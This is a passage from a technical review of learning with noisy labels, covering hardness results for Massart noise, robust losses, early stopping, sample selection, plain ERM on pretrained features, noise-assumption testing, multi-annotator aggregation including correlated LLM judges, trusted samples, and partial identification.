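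Statistical query (SQ) algorithms form a much larger family. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proves, without a hardness assumption, that no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant multiple of $\eta$, even when OPT is close to zero. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raises this limit to $\eta$ itself, also without a hardness assumption.

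Nasser and Tiegel's examples show how weak the guarantee may be. A fraction $1-\eta$ of the labels are the same, say "cat", so with $\eta=0.1$ the rule "always cat" has an error of 10%. Some halfspace fits the labels almost perfectly and the vast majority of inputs have no noise, but no efficient SQ algorithm can do better than "always cat".

*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such limit for all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that LWE takes nearly exponential time to solve. The proof turns LWE equations into examples that a halfspace fits with a little Massart noise, and it turns random numbers into examples whose labels are almost independent of the inputs. An efficient learner with a low enough error could tell the two apart and so solve LWE.

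This limit is again an unspecified constant multiple of $\eta$, so a constant-factor improvement may still be possible. The SQ limit leaves no room for such an improvement by SQ algorithms, but an algorithm outside that family could still get below it. Together, the two limits make it unlikely that any efficient method can come close to OPT for every distribution of inputs.

Assuming Gaussian inputs helps here too. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) gives an algorithm that first tests the data and, if they pass, outputs a halfspace with close to the optimal error. The number of examples it needs is roughly $d$ raised to an exponent that, for a fixed noise bound $\eta$, grows like a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas the exponent for arbitrary labels grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and factors that depend on $\eta$, the exponent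 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is about 100 under Massart noise and about 10,000 for arbitrary labels.

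## Training methods that use no noise model, and what they assume

Few of the proofs for halfspace algorithms apply to neural networks, which companies usually use to sort pictures. Training a network means adjusting its weights step by step to reduce a loss on the training examples. A large network can fit almost any labels, so training it for a long time on noisy data tends to make it memorise the annotators' mistakes. Researchers have proposed many noise-agnostic remedies, which require no description of the noise. The example of a target and its opposite shows that no such method works under every noise process, so each one relies on an assumption about the noise, whether or not its inventors state it.

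### Losses that sum to a constant

A network usually outputs a probability for each class, and the standard loss, *cross-entropy*, is $-\ln q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability it gives the observed label $k$. One way to handle label noise is to replace cross-entropy with a *noise-tolerant* loss. Under the definition used in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), a loss is noise-tolerant if the classifier that minimises it on noisy data predicts the true classes as accurately as the one that minimises it on clean data.

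Ghosh and colleagues gave a well-known sufficient condition in 2015, which Toner reviews. Let $L(q,k)$ be the loss when the network outputs the probabilities $q$ and the label is $k$. The losses over all $c$ labels must add up to the same constant for every output:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{c}L(q,k)=C .$$

The *mean absolute error*, $2(1-q_k)$, meets this condition. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the losses for the labels "cat" and "dog" are 0.2 and 1.8, which sum to 2. If it gives "cat" 0.5, both losses are 1, and the sum is still 2. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition, because its sums in these two cases are 2.41 and 1.39.

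Suppose symmetric noise at rate $\eta$ replaces the true label $y$. The average loss on the observed label is then

$$(1-\eta)L(q,y)+\frac{\eta}{c-1}\big(C-L(q,y)\big)=\Big(1-\frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\Big)L(q,y)+\frac{\eta\, C}{c-1}.$$

The noise multiplies every network's average loss by the same factor, which is less than 1, and adds the same constant. As long as $\eta<(c-1)/c$, the factor is positive, so the noise doesn't change which of two networks has the lower average loss.

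Cross-entropy doesn't have this property, but it can still find the right classes. If annotators flip 30% of the labels, the output that minimises cross-entropy for an animal that is certainly a cat is 70% "cat", so the network still answers "cat". With enough data and a flexible enough network, both losses lead to the same answers. In practice, they differ in how strongly they respond to a label to which the network gives a low probability. For a label with probability 0.001, a small increase in that label's score reduces cross-entropy at a rate of 0.999 and mean absolute error at a rate of only 0.002. Mean absolute error therefore puts little pressure on the network to fit such labels, many of which are wrong. But the correct label of an unusual animal may also start with a low probability, and then the network may never learn it. Toner reports that mean absolute error tends to fit the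 data too loosely for this sort of task. Dividing another loss by its sum over all labels makes it meet the condition, but this often has the same drawback.

The method implicitly assumes that the noise is symmetric. It fails for the careless annotators from the opening section, who label 60% of dogs "cat". For a dog picture, the mean absolute error averages $1.2-0.4\,q_{\text{cat}}$, which is lowest when the network is certain that the dog is a cat. Later researchers derived a similar condition for some unequal flip rates, but they assumed that correct labels outnumber each kind of wrong one. Toner concludes that noise-tolerant losses are rare and do not exist for most noise models.

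### Stopping before the network memorises

Early in training, a network treats similar pictures alike. Suppose 100 similar pictures show cats, and annotators labelled 70 of them "cat" and 30 "dog". The 70 correct labels outweigh the 30 wrong ones, so the network first learns to answer "cat" for all of them. Later it learns to tell the pictures apart and reproduce the 30 mistakes. *Early stopping* ends training before that happens.

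Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, describe a theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak that supports this account. It shows that a network with one hidden layer, trained with early stopping, tolerates class-dependent noise up to a rate of

$$\frac{1}{4(K-1)}$$

with $K$ classes. This is 25% for two classes but only 2.8% for ten. The theorem also restricts the data. As Toner describes it, the inputs must form clusters, which matches the example of the 100 similar cats.

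This account holds only if most labels within each group of similar pictures are correct. If annotators label 80% of hairless cats "dog", the network learns that mistake first. It would memorise the correct 20% of labels later, as exceptions, but early stopping prevents this.

### Keeping the examples that are easy to fit

If a network learns correct labels first, then examples with wrong labels should have larger losses partway through training. *Small-loss selection* uses this difference to pick examples whose labels are probably correct. In Co-Teaching, two networks train together and each selects small-loss examples for the other. DivideMix fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses. It ignores the labels of examples assigned to the high-loss curve but still learns from their pictures.

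For hairless cats, this selection can do more harm than ignoring the noise. The method keeps the 80% of labels that are "dog" because they are easy to fit, and it discards the correct labels because they have large losses.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced similar noise. They degraded CIFAR-10 pictures with blur, fog, random specks and other corruptions, then had four trained classifiers label the results. They took each picture's training label from one of the four classifiers, chosen at random. They compared these labels with an existing benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label undamaged pictures. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures after training on the *undamaged* pictures with each set of labels.

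| Source of the labels | Labels wrong | Plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |

In the last three rows the noise rates are nearly equal, but Co-Teaching's accuracy differs by more than 20 points. The damage had caused many different animals and vehicles to be given the same wrong label. Under moderate Gaussian noise, the share of pictures labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the pictures with that label showed frogs. Islam and colleagues argue that such concentrated errors are easy to fit, partly because a wrong label can look plausible for a damaged picture. That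 plausibility cannot be the whole explanation, since Co-Teaching also failed when the networks saw only the undamaged pictures.

The DivideMix results are harder to interpret. The method did worse than plain training in every reported comparison, even with few wrong labels, so the training set-up may have been unfavourable to it. The learning experiments also cover only CIFAR-10.

Selection methods also need some way to decide how many labels to reject. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared ways of finding wrong labels by having each method flag a share of the examples equal to the noise rate. This makes the comparison fair, but a company with only noisy labels would have to get that rate from another source.

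### Ignoring the noise

The simplest method, plain ERM, is to train on the noisy labels as if they were correct. The main theorem of Zhu and colleagues' paper, subtitled "Ignorance Is Bliss", is that this method is close to the best possible in a certain worst-case sense.

The theorem depends on how much of the true signal survives in the labels of each picture. Let $p_i(x)$ be the true probability of class $i$ and $\tilde p_i(x)$ its probability among the noisy labels. The *relative signal strength* at $x$ is

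$$\mathcal M(x)=\min_j\frac{\max_i\tilde p_i(x)-\tilde p_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x)-p_j(x)},$$

with $0/0$ counted as infinite. The numerator is the lead of the most common noisy label over label $j$, and the denominator is the lead of the most probable true class over class $j$. Suppose a picture certainly shows a dog, and annotators label it "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 30% and "fox" 10%. In the noisy labels, "dog" leads "cat" by 30 points and "fox" by 50, while both true leads are 100 points. The relative signal strength is therefore 0.3. If "fox" were the most common label, it would be zero. With two classes and a flip rate of $\eta(x)<\frac12$, it is $1-2\eta(x)$, the factor by which the noise shrank the gaps in the earlier formulas.

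Choose a threshold $\kappa>0$ and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of pictures with a strength of $\kappa$ or less. On all other pictures, a wrong answer adds at most $1/\kappa$ times as much to the clean error as to the error on noisy labels. On the weak pictures it adds at most 1. Hence, for any classifier,

$$\text{excess clean error}\;\leq\;\varepsilon+\frac1\kappa\,\big(\text{excess error on noisy labels}\big),$$

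where each excess is relative to the Bayes classifier for that kind of label. ERM reduces the last term as the sample grows. If the hypothesis class contains the best rule for the noisy labels, the expected excess clean error of ERM is at most

$$\varepsilon+\text{a term of order }\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac Vn},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $n$ is the sample size and $V$ is the *Natarajan dimension*, a version of the VC dimension for more than two classes.

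The lower bound from the earlier identifiability section has the same form, with $\frac{K-1}{K}\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. It is smaller because it allows for a learner that can identify the pictures with no usable signal and guesses at random on them.

Another theorem covers strengths that approach zero gradually. If the share of pictures with a strength of at most $\kappa$ never exceeds $\varepsilon+C\kappa^\alpha$, the part of the bound above $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $n^{-\alpha/(2+2\alpha)}$. For $\alpha=1$, halving that part requires about 16 times as much data. ERM achieves this rate and does not require the values of $\alpha$, $C$ or $\varepsilon$.

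These results show that no method can do much better than plain training on *every* problem with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$. Ignoring the noise is therefore nearly optimal for a learner that knows nothing more about it, but a learner that does know more may do far better on its own problem. Suppose half the pictures show dogs and annotators label 60% of the dogs "cat", so that the signal strength is zero for all dogs and $\varepsilon$ is 50%. Plain training gets every dog wrong, while loss correction with known flip rates can get them all right.

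Priebe and colleagues make a similar distinction. They prove that with enough data, suitable neural networks approach the error of the Bayes classifier under symmetric noise at any rate below $(K-1)/K$, with no countermeasures. Unequal flip rates can increase error substantially even when most labels are correct. They quote a 1992 result by Gábor Lugosi that flip rates of 10% and 30% can double the Bayes classifier's error if the pictures are ambiguous. They conjecture that under general noise, methods that use the data to estimate the noise will outperform methods that ignore it. This is compatible with the near-optimality of ERM, because estimating the noise requires an extra assumption, such as anchor points.

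### A simple classifier on pretrained features

The theorem does not establish how much data a large network needs, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that specialised methods often beat plain training by a wide margin. They therefore split the task in two. First, a network trained without the noisy labels turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its *features*. Then a linear classifier learns from these features and the noisy labels. The classifier has little capacity to memorise individual wrong labels because it is linear.

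Most of the experiments used features from DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, accuracy was 99.25% with no wrong labels, 99.11% with 50% wrong and 95.50% with 80% wrong. At 90%, where the labels carry no information, accuracy fell to 10.13%, about the same as guessing.

They also used CIFAR-10N, the human labels that Wei and colleagues had collected for CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100N, a companion set with 100 classes. The table compares the results with those of two methods from the public leaderboard for these data, where ProMix was the strongest entry.

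| Training labels | Linear, DINOv2 features | Linear, features from unlabelled CIFAR pictures | ProMix | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9% wrong) | 98.69% | 91.78% | 97.65% | 95.01% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels (40% wrong) | 95.71% | 87.84% | 96.34% | 92.56% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.17% | 57.95% | 73.79% | 71.13% |

The linear classifier on DINOv2 features beats the leaderboard except on the worst labels, where ProMix does better. Most of this advantage seems to come from DINOv2, because with features learned only from CIFAR pictures (third column), ignoring the noise does worse than both specialised methods in every row. Replacing cross-entropy with other losses on the DINOv2 features changed accuracy on human labels by at most about one point, so the choice of features mattered much more than the choice of loss.

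Zhu and colleagues also tried adjusting the features during a second stage of training. With a smaller version of DINOv2, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.09% to 98.23% when the labels were correct, but lowered it from 91.14% to 67.42% with the worst human labels. Ignoring the noise therefore worked only when the classifier was too simple to memorise it.

Later evidence for plain training is mixed. In Islam and colleagues' experiments, it held up much better than Co-Teaching when wrong labels were concentrated in a few classes, but Co-Teaching did better by 1 to 5 points when fewer than a quarter of the labels were wrong.

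### What 211 experiments tested

All but three of the 211 experiments in Toner's review of papers on robust losses used class-preserving noise. The other three moved 60% of the labels of some classes to another class.

Most of the other experiments used symmetric noise at rates below the critical rate of $(c-1)/c$, or flips between particular pairs of classes at rates up to 45%. With enough data and a flexible enough network, ordinary training succeeds in all these cases. Toner concludes that methods differ in such tests mainly because some overfit more than others. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the annotators' most common answer is wrong.

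Except for symmetric noise, this count depends on Toner's inference that the pictures are clear, which he bases on the accuracy of the best classifiers. The inference works well for CIFAR-10, as shown earlier, but less well for CIFAR-100. If annotators move 40% of the labels in one class to another, a picture's most likely class is sure to remain the most likely only when its probability is at least 75%. The best accuracy he gives for CIFAR-100 is 94.55%, so up to 22% of the pictures could fall below that level. His conclusion is plausible for CIFAR-100, since most of its pictures are clear, but the accuracy figure does not establish it.

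The inference is weakest for Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs and the only data set in the review with real labelling errors. About 38% of its labels are wrong, often because of confusion between similar categories such as sweaters and knitwear. Toner counts this noise as class-preserving but does not include Clothing1M in his list of test accuracies. Even with an overall error rate of 38%, most sweaters could be labelled "knitwear", and then the noise would not be class-preserving for sweaters.

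### How human mistakes differ

Zhu and colleagues' experiments allow a direct comparison between kinds of noise, because they used the same DINOv2 features and the same type of classifier throughout. About 40% of the labels are wrong in each of these cases:

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.25% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 99.10% |
| Human, worst labels, 40.21% | 95.71% |
| Synthetic, dependent on the picture, 40% | 93.35% |

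Symmetric noise lowers accuracy by 0.15 points and human noise lowers it by 3.5 points, over twenty times as much. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most probable label is wrong for at most 4% of the pictures, which is close to the loss from human noise. The loss is larger still on CIFAR-100N, where accuracy falls from 92.85% on clean labels to 83.17%. Tests with symmetric noise thus greatly understate the harm from human mistakes at the same rate.

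Synthetic noise can also be too harsh. Islam and colleagues compared their labels with CIFAR-10H, which records how often people gave each answer for the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Mild weather effects and other mild changes, such as lower contrast, produced the closest matches, while severe specks and blur produced less human-like labels. The settings in which Co-Teaching failed are therefore among the less realistic for ordinary photographs. They may be more realistic for damaged or unclear pictures, but CIFAR-10H contains no human labels for those.

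Medical scans are a harder case. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that methods which restrain a network from memorising labels often fall short when the noise is severe, and that early methods for estimating flip rates performed poorly on real data, which lack reliable anchor points.

### Choosing with noisy validation data

All these methods leave something to choose, such as the loss, the stopping point or the number of examples to keep. Practitioners usually hold back some labelled pictures, the *validation set*, and choose whatever scores best on them. If no clean labels are available, the validation labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels.

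Toner tested this for early stopping. He trained networks with six losses on ten data sets with artificial noise and stopped when accuracy on noisy validation labels had not improved for ten passes through the data. In 93% of the 60 combinations, the resulting accuracy matched or beat that from stopping on clean validation labels, within the margin of error. On MNIST (handwritten digits) with symmetric noise and cross-entropy, both ways of stopping gave about 88% accuracy, compared with 34% without early stopping.

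Theory predicts this under symmetric noise, because a rule's error on noisy labels increases linearly with its error on clean ones. Toner proves that symmetric noise below the critical rate is the only kind for which selecting by noisy validation score yields the best candidate for every data distribution and every set of candidates.

Even if noise preserves the most probable label, validation on noisy labels can select the worse of two classifiers. Toner gives an example with three classes in which every picture has one correct label. Annotators choose that label 60% of the time, a second label 35% and a third 5%. One classifier labels 60% of the pictures correctly and gives the second label for the rest, so its accuracy on noisy labels is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.35=50\%$. A better classifier labels 70% of the pictures correctly and gives the third label for the rest, but it scores only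 $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.05=43.5\%$. Class-preserving noise does guarantee that a Bayes classifier, if it is among the candidates, gets the best expected score.

Such failures happen in practice. When Toner used noisy labels to choose the depth of decision trees, with 42% of labels flipped between pairs of classes, the chosen tree's accuracy on clean labels was 18% below the best. He suggests that networks avoid this problem because all their kinds of error tend to be lowest at about the same time in training, so the noisy and clean scores peak together.

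Stopping training based on noisy validation labels works as well as using clean ones only while the noise is class-preserving, meaning that it leaves the most probable label unchanged. In Toner's tests on MNIST with unequal flips, the two methods performed equally well up to a noise rate of 33%, where the most probable label changed, and diverged immediately above it. Noisy validation labels would also mislead a company whose annotators label 80% of hairless cats "dog", because a network that copies the mistake gets a higher validation score than one that classifies the cats correctly.

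## Testing or replacing a noise assumption

A company cannot use noisy validation labels to find a mistake that they share with the training labels, but it may be able to check other consequences of its assumption about the noise. Suppose it believes that every picture has one correct label and that annotators flip at most 10% of the labels for any breed. If half the pictures of one breed are labeled "cat", that belief must be wrong.

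Such a check can refute an assumption but cannot confirm it. Its result depends only on the sample, so it accepts equally often under any two explanations that produce the same observed distribution. In the earlier example of a target and its opposite, a test of whether most labels are correct should accept when 30% of them are wrong, but it will then accept just as often when 70% are wrong.

### What a test can certify

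*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) introduced *testable learning* for algorithms whose guarantees require a particular distribution of inputs, such as a Gaussian. A tester examines the data first. If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester must accept with probability at least 3/4. On any distribution the tester accepts with probability 1/4 or more, the learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest disagreement rate in its class.

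The tester checks properties that are weaker than being Gaussian but enough for the learner's proof. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) does this with *moments*, which are averages of products of features. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes that no test can establish that inputs from an arbitrary distribution are Gaussian. For example, somebody might generate a trillion points from a Gaussian and then draw all inputs from that fixed list. Their distribution is not Gaussian, but a sample of a thousand inputs would look as if it were.

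Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, extended the idea from the inputs to the noise. They study halfspaces with a threshold of zero. Their algorithm either rejects the data or accepts them and outputs a halfspace $h$, with two guarantees:

- If the inputs are Gaussian and the labels come from such a halfspace with Massart noise at a rate bounded below one half, the algorithm accepts with high probability.
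- Whatever the data are, if the algorithm accepts, then with high probability $h$ disagrees with at most $\varepsilon$ more of the observed labels than the best halfspace does.

Testing for random flips directly would mean estimating the label probabilities at every input, which is impossible because no input occurs twice. Goel and colleagues instead compare $h$ with its rivals. Let $g$ be another halfspace and $W$ the set of inputs on which $g$ and $h$ differ. Within $W$, one of the two conflicts with the label and the other does not, so

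$$\mathrm{dis}(h)-\mathrm{dis}(g)=2\Pr[\,x\in W,\ h(x)\neq\tilde y\,]-\Pr[\,x\in W\,].$$

Suppose $h$ conflicts with 30% of the labels and the boundaries of $g$ and $h$ meet at an angle of 18 degrees. For Gaussian inputs, $W$ contains $18/180=10\%$ of the examples. If the flips are random, $W$ also contains about 10% of the conflicts, which is 3% of all examples. Switching to $g$ would remove those conflicts but create new ones on the rest of $W$, about 7% of all examples, so $g$ would conflict with about 4 percentage points more of the labels than $h$ does.

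There are too many rivals to check one by one, so the algorithm cuts the input space into thin strips parallel to the boundary of $h$ and compares the moments in each strip with those of a Gaussian. It does this once for all the examples and once for those whose labels conflict with $h$. If both sets pass, the calculation above holds approximately for every rival at once. Massart noise can make the conflicts cluster in some places, so in that case the algorithm uses a weaker second check that any subset of a Gaussian sample can pass.

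Acceptance certifies only the agnostic guarantee, which ERM provides without any test. The algorithm's advantage over ERM is that it runs in polynomial time for any fixed noise bound below one half. A company can try it first and run a slower agnostic method only if it rejects. Acceptance does not show that the noise is Massart, and the guarantee covers error on the observed labels, which may differ from the correct ones. If annotators consistently follow the wrong halfspace, the labels appear noiseless and the test accepts them, provided the inputs look Gaussian.

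A rejection also does not show which assumption failed. The yes-or-no features of the cat pictures are not Gaussian, so the algorithm could reject the data even if the annotators' mistakes were perfectly random.

Testing requires much more computation as the permitted noise approaches one half. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* proves that statistical query algorithms need resources of roughly $d^{1/\beta^2}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $\beta=1-2\eta$, and $\eta$ is the noise bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponent is about 6 for a noise bound of 30% and 100 for 45%. When the noise is exactly one half, the labels are coin tosses, and learning is trivial because every rule is equally good. But Goel and colleagues show that certifying that the labels are coin tosses is as hard as agnostic learning, because the hardest agnostic problems produce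 labels that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses.

Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, address the narrower question of whether flip rates differ between the two classes. Their test uses anchor points and logistic regression, a standard formula for how the probability of a label varies with the features. The user no longer has to assume equal flip rates but must trust the anchor points and the formula.

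### Several labels for each picture

A company can also collect more information. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the true answers. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model, each annotator has a separate table of flip probabilities, and the answers are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among pictures of the same class, one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely.

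The EM algorithm can start from the majority label for each picture. It estimates each annotator's flip rates as if those labels were correct, then uses the rates to recalculate the probability that each picture shows a cat, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

To see how agreement can reveal accuracy, suppose annotator $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ about cats and dogs alike, and let $g_i=2p_i-1$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a_{ij}$ satisfies

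$$2a_{ij}-1=g_i\,g_j .$$

If the first two annotators agree on 74% of the pictures, then $g_1g_2=0.48$. Their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, or 98% and 75%, and more pictures will not show which. Now add a third annotator, who agrees with the first on 66% of the pictures and with the second on 62%. This gives $g_1g_3=0.32$ and $g_2g_3=0.24$, so

$$g_1^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64 .$$

The positive root gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The negative root gives 10%, 20% and 30%, which fit the agreement rates equally well. To choose between them, the company must know from another source that a particular annotator is right more often than wrong.

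Three annotators are also enough when their flip rates differ between cats and dogs. The seven unknowns are then six flip rates and the share of cats. The eight possible combinations of three labels have probabilities that sum to 1, which leaves seven numbers to determine the unknowns. With two annotators, there are five unknowns and only three numbers. Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem shows that the solution for three annotators is unique, apart from renaming the classes, if every class occurs and each annotator's table is invertible. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof by Liu and colleagues that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient, even if the table varies with the picture.

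In that last case, pictures with the same table must include both classes. If a breed contains only cats, and each annotator independently calls 80% of them "dog", the votes look exactly like those for a dog breed that annotators mislabel 20% of the time.

The three labels can be answers to different questions about the same example. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) is about pictures tagged for several objects. Noisy tags for "collar" and "kennel" can serve as the second and third labels for "dog", provided they are independent of each other once we know whether the picture shows a dog.

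### When annotators share a mistake

Conditional independence fails if annotators learn from the same source. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and three annotators use a field guide that is wrong about one breed of cat and one equally common breed of dog. Together, these breeds make up 10% of the pictures. All three annotators follow the guide and mislabel these breeds, and each independently mislabels 10% of the other pictures.

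Each annotator is right about $0.9\times0.9=81\%$ of the pictures. Any two annotators agree on all pictures of the two breeds and on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the rest, so they agree on 83.8% of pictures overall. The agreement formula then gives $g^2=0.676$, which implies an accuracy of 91.1%. When all three annotators call one of the misdescribed cats "dog", the independent model gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.9%.

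The problem cannot be detected from the three annotators' votes, because three independent annotators with 91.1% accuracy would produce every combination of labels exactly as often as three who share the guide. A fourth annotator makes a test possible in principle, but the difference is small. All four would agree on 69.1% of the pictures if they shared the guide and 68.9% if they were independent.

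Human mistakes do seem to cluster on the same pictures. In the CIFAR-10 labels that Wei and colleagues collected, three workers labeled each picture, and a single worker was wrong about 18% of the time. If every picture were equally difficult and mistakes were independent, all three workers would label about 55% of the pictures correctly, but they did so for nearly 60%. The model can account for some of this difference by letting some classes be harder than others, but it cannot account for a breed within a class that misleads everyone.

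The same problem arises when language models judge the output of other AI systems, because many of the judges share training data and prompts. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which knowing each judge's error rates exactly does not prevent a wrong answer. Three judges vote on whether an item belongs to class 0 or class 1, which are equally likely. The first and third tend to vote alike, and the second tends to differ from them. For the votes 0, 1, 1, a method that assumes independence gives class 1 a probability of 96.8%, while the true probability is 3.8%. These votes occur for about 48 in 10,000 items of class 0 but only 2 in 10,000 of class 1, which the separate error rates do not show.

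Adding more judges may not help either. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that even if each judge is right more often than not, the judges may sometimes agree on the wrong answer. A method that assumes independence then keeps making errors however many judges vote, while a method given the pattern of dependence can approach zero error. Their method allows for dependence between pairs of judges, and they report that it did better than the older methods on three real data sets.

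With repeated labels, a company needs to know how its annotators' mistakes are related and that the annotators are not mostly wrong, but it no longer needs to know how often they are wrong. Independent mistakes are more plausible among people with different training than among three colleagues who use the same guide.

### A small trusted sample

If two explanations imply different answers, a few correct labels may be enough to choose between them. Suppose the company can't tell whether a hairless breed that makes up 10% of its pictures consists of cats or dogs. An expert can tell from one picture of the breed. Even if the expert labels randomly chosen pictures, the chance that none of $n$ pictures shows the breed is $0.9^n$, which falls below 1% at $n=44$.

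The earlier example of class-conditional noise takes slightly fewer. Under one explanation, all animals with pointed ears are cats and all those with long snouts are dogs. Under the other, 12.5% of animals with pointed ears are dogs and 37.5% of those with long snouts are cats. The exceptions would make up

$$0.675\times0.125+0.125\times0.375\approx13.1\%$$

of all pictures. A single exception in the trusted sample rules out the first explanation. If the second is true, the probability that 33 random pictures contain no exception is below 1%. So the company can check 33 pictures and accept the first explanation if it finds none.

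Noisy data can be valuable alongside a few trusted examples because they narrow the possible answers. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant call this setting *semi-verified learning* in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. An unknown share $\alpha$ of a large data set is genuine, the rest may be anything, and the trusted examples are a small additional set known to be genuine. A list-decodable learner produces $m$ candidate answers from the large data set, and the trusted examples are then used to select one.

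They estimate that about $\log m$ trusted examples are enough to select among $m$ candidates. For classification, if one candidate is the target, the sample size from the first PAC proof applies, with the $m$ candidates in place of the $|H|$ rules. For an error below 5% with 99% confidence, the company would need 125 trusted pictures for five candidates and 231 for a thousand. Without the noisy data, it would have to choose among all 3.5 billion cat rules, which takes 532 trusted pictures.

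A learner that needs only $k$ trusted examples can work without any if it is allowed to output a list of answers. It draws many groups of $k$ examples from the untrusted data and computes one answer from each group as if that group were trusted. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $k=3$, about one group in 125 is entirely genuine, so a list of a few hundred answers very probably contains a good one.

The selected answer can be no more accurate than the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced lists of low accuracy, which also limited what trusted data could achieve. The best way to combine a trusted sample with an untrusted one is still an open question.

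Trusted data can also supply the table of flip probabilities for loss correction. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) first trains a classifier to predict the annotators' labels, then averages its predicted probabilities over the trusted pictures of each class. If the classifier gives "cat" an average probability of 60% on trusted pictures of dogs, the estimated probability that annotators label a dog "cat" is 60%. Estimating one table for all pictures still assumes that the flip rates depend only on the class.

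All these uses depend on the expert and on how the expert's pictures were chosen. Charikar and his co-authors require the trusted examples to come from the clean distribution. An expert who sets aside doubtful pictures may never label a hairless animal, and an expert who learned from the annotators' field guide will repeat its mistakes. The untrusted data must also have some genuine content, or they add nothing to the trusted sample.

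### Reporting an interval

A company without repeated or trusted labels can still report every answer that fits its data. Economists call this *partial identification*. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) applies it to data with errors and requires only an upper bound $\lambda$ on the share of records that are wrong.

Suppose 60% of 1,000 records are labeled "cat", and at most 10% of the labels are wrong. The possible true share of cats depends on how the errors arise.

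In the *corrupted sampling* model, errors may depend on the true answer. All 100 wrong records might be dogs recorded as cats, which leaves 500 cats, or cats recorded as dogs, which makes 700. If $Q$ is the observed share, the true share lies in

$$[\,Q-\lambda,\;Q+\lambda\,]=[0.5,\;0.7].$$

In the *contaminated sampling* model, which matches Huber contamination, errors strike without regard to the true answer. The 900 correct records are then a fair sample of all the animals. Between 500 and 600 of them say "cat", because anywhere from none to all of the 100 wrong records might do so. The true share therefore lies in

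$$\left[\frac{Q-\lambda}{1-\lambda},\;\frac{Q}{1-\lambda}\right]=\left[\frac{0.5}{0.9},\;\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right]\approx[0.556,\;0.667].$$

Both formulas come from an earlier version of the article, Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992). They hold for the observed distribution itself, so more records reduce only the sampling error in $Q$. Both intervals contain the observed 60%, and the data cannot rule out that every record is correct. The intervals widen as $\lambda$ rises. At $\lambda=0.4$ the upper limit reaches 100% in both models, and at $\lambda=0.6$ both intervals run from 0 to 100%.

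The approach gives a finite range even for the insurance claims discussed earlier, of which 99% were for \$1,000 and 1% for \$10 million. Suppose up to 1% of the records are contaminated. If the company deletes the highest 1%, the mean is \$1,000, and if it deletes the lowest 1%, the mean is \$102,000. The true mean must lie between these figures. Robust statisticians work out, before seeing the data, how far an estimate could be wrong, and for the mean there is no limit. Horowitz and Manski instead work out which values remain possible once the data are in. Under corrupted sampling, however, the mean has no upper limit, because a wrong record may have replaced a genuine claim of any size.

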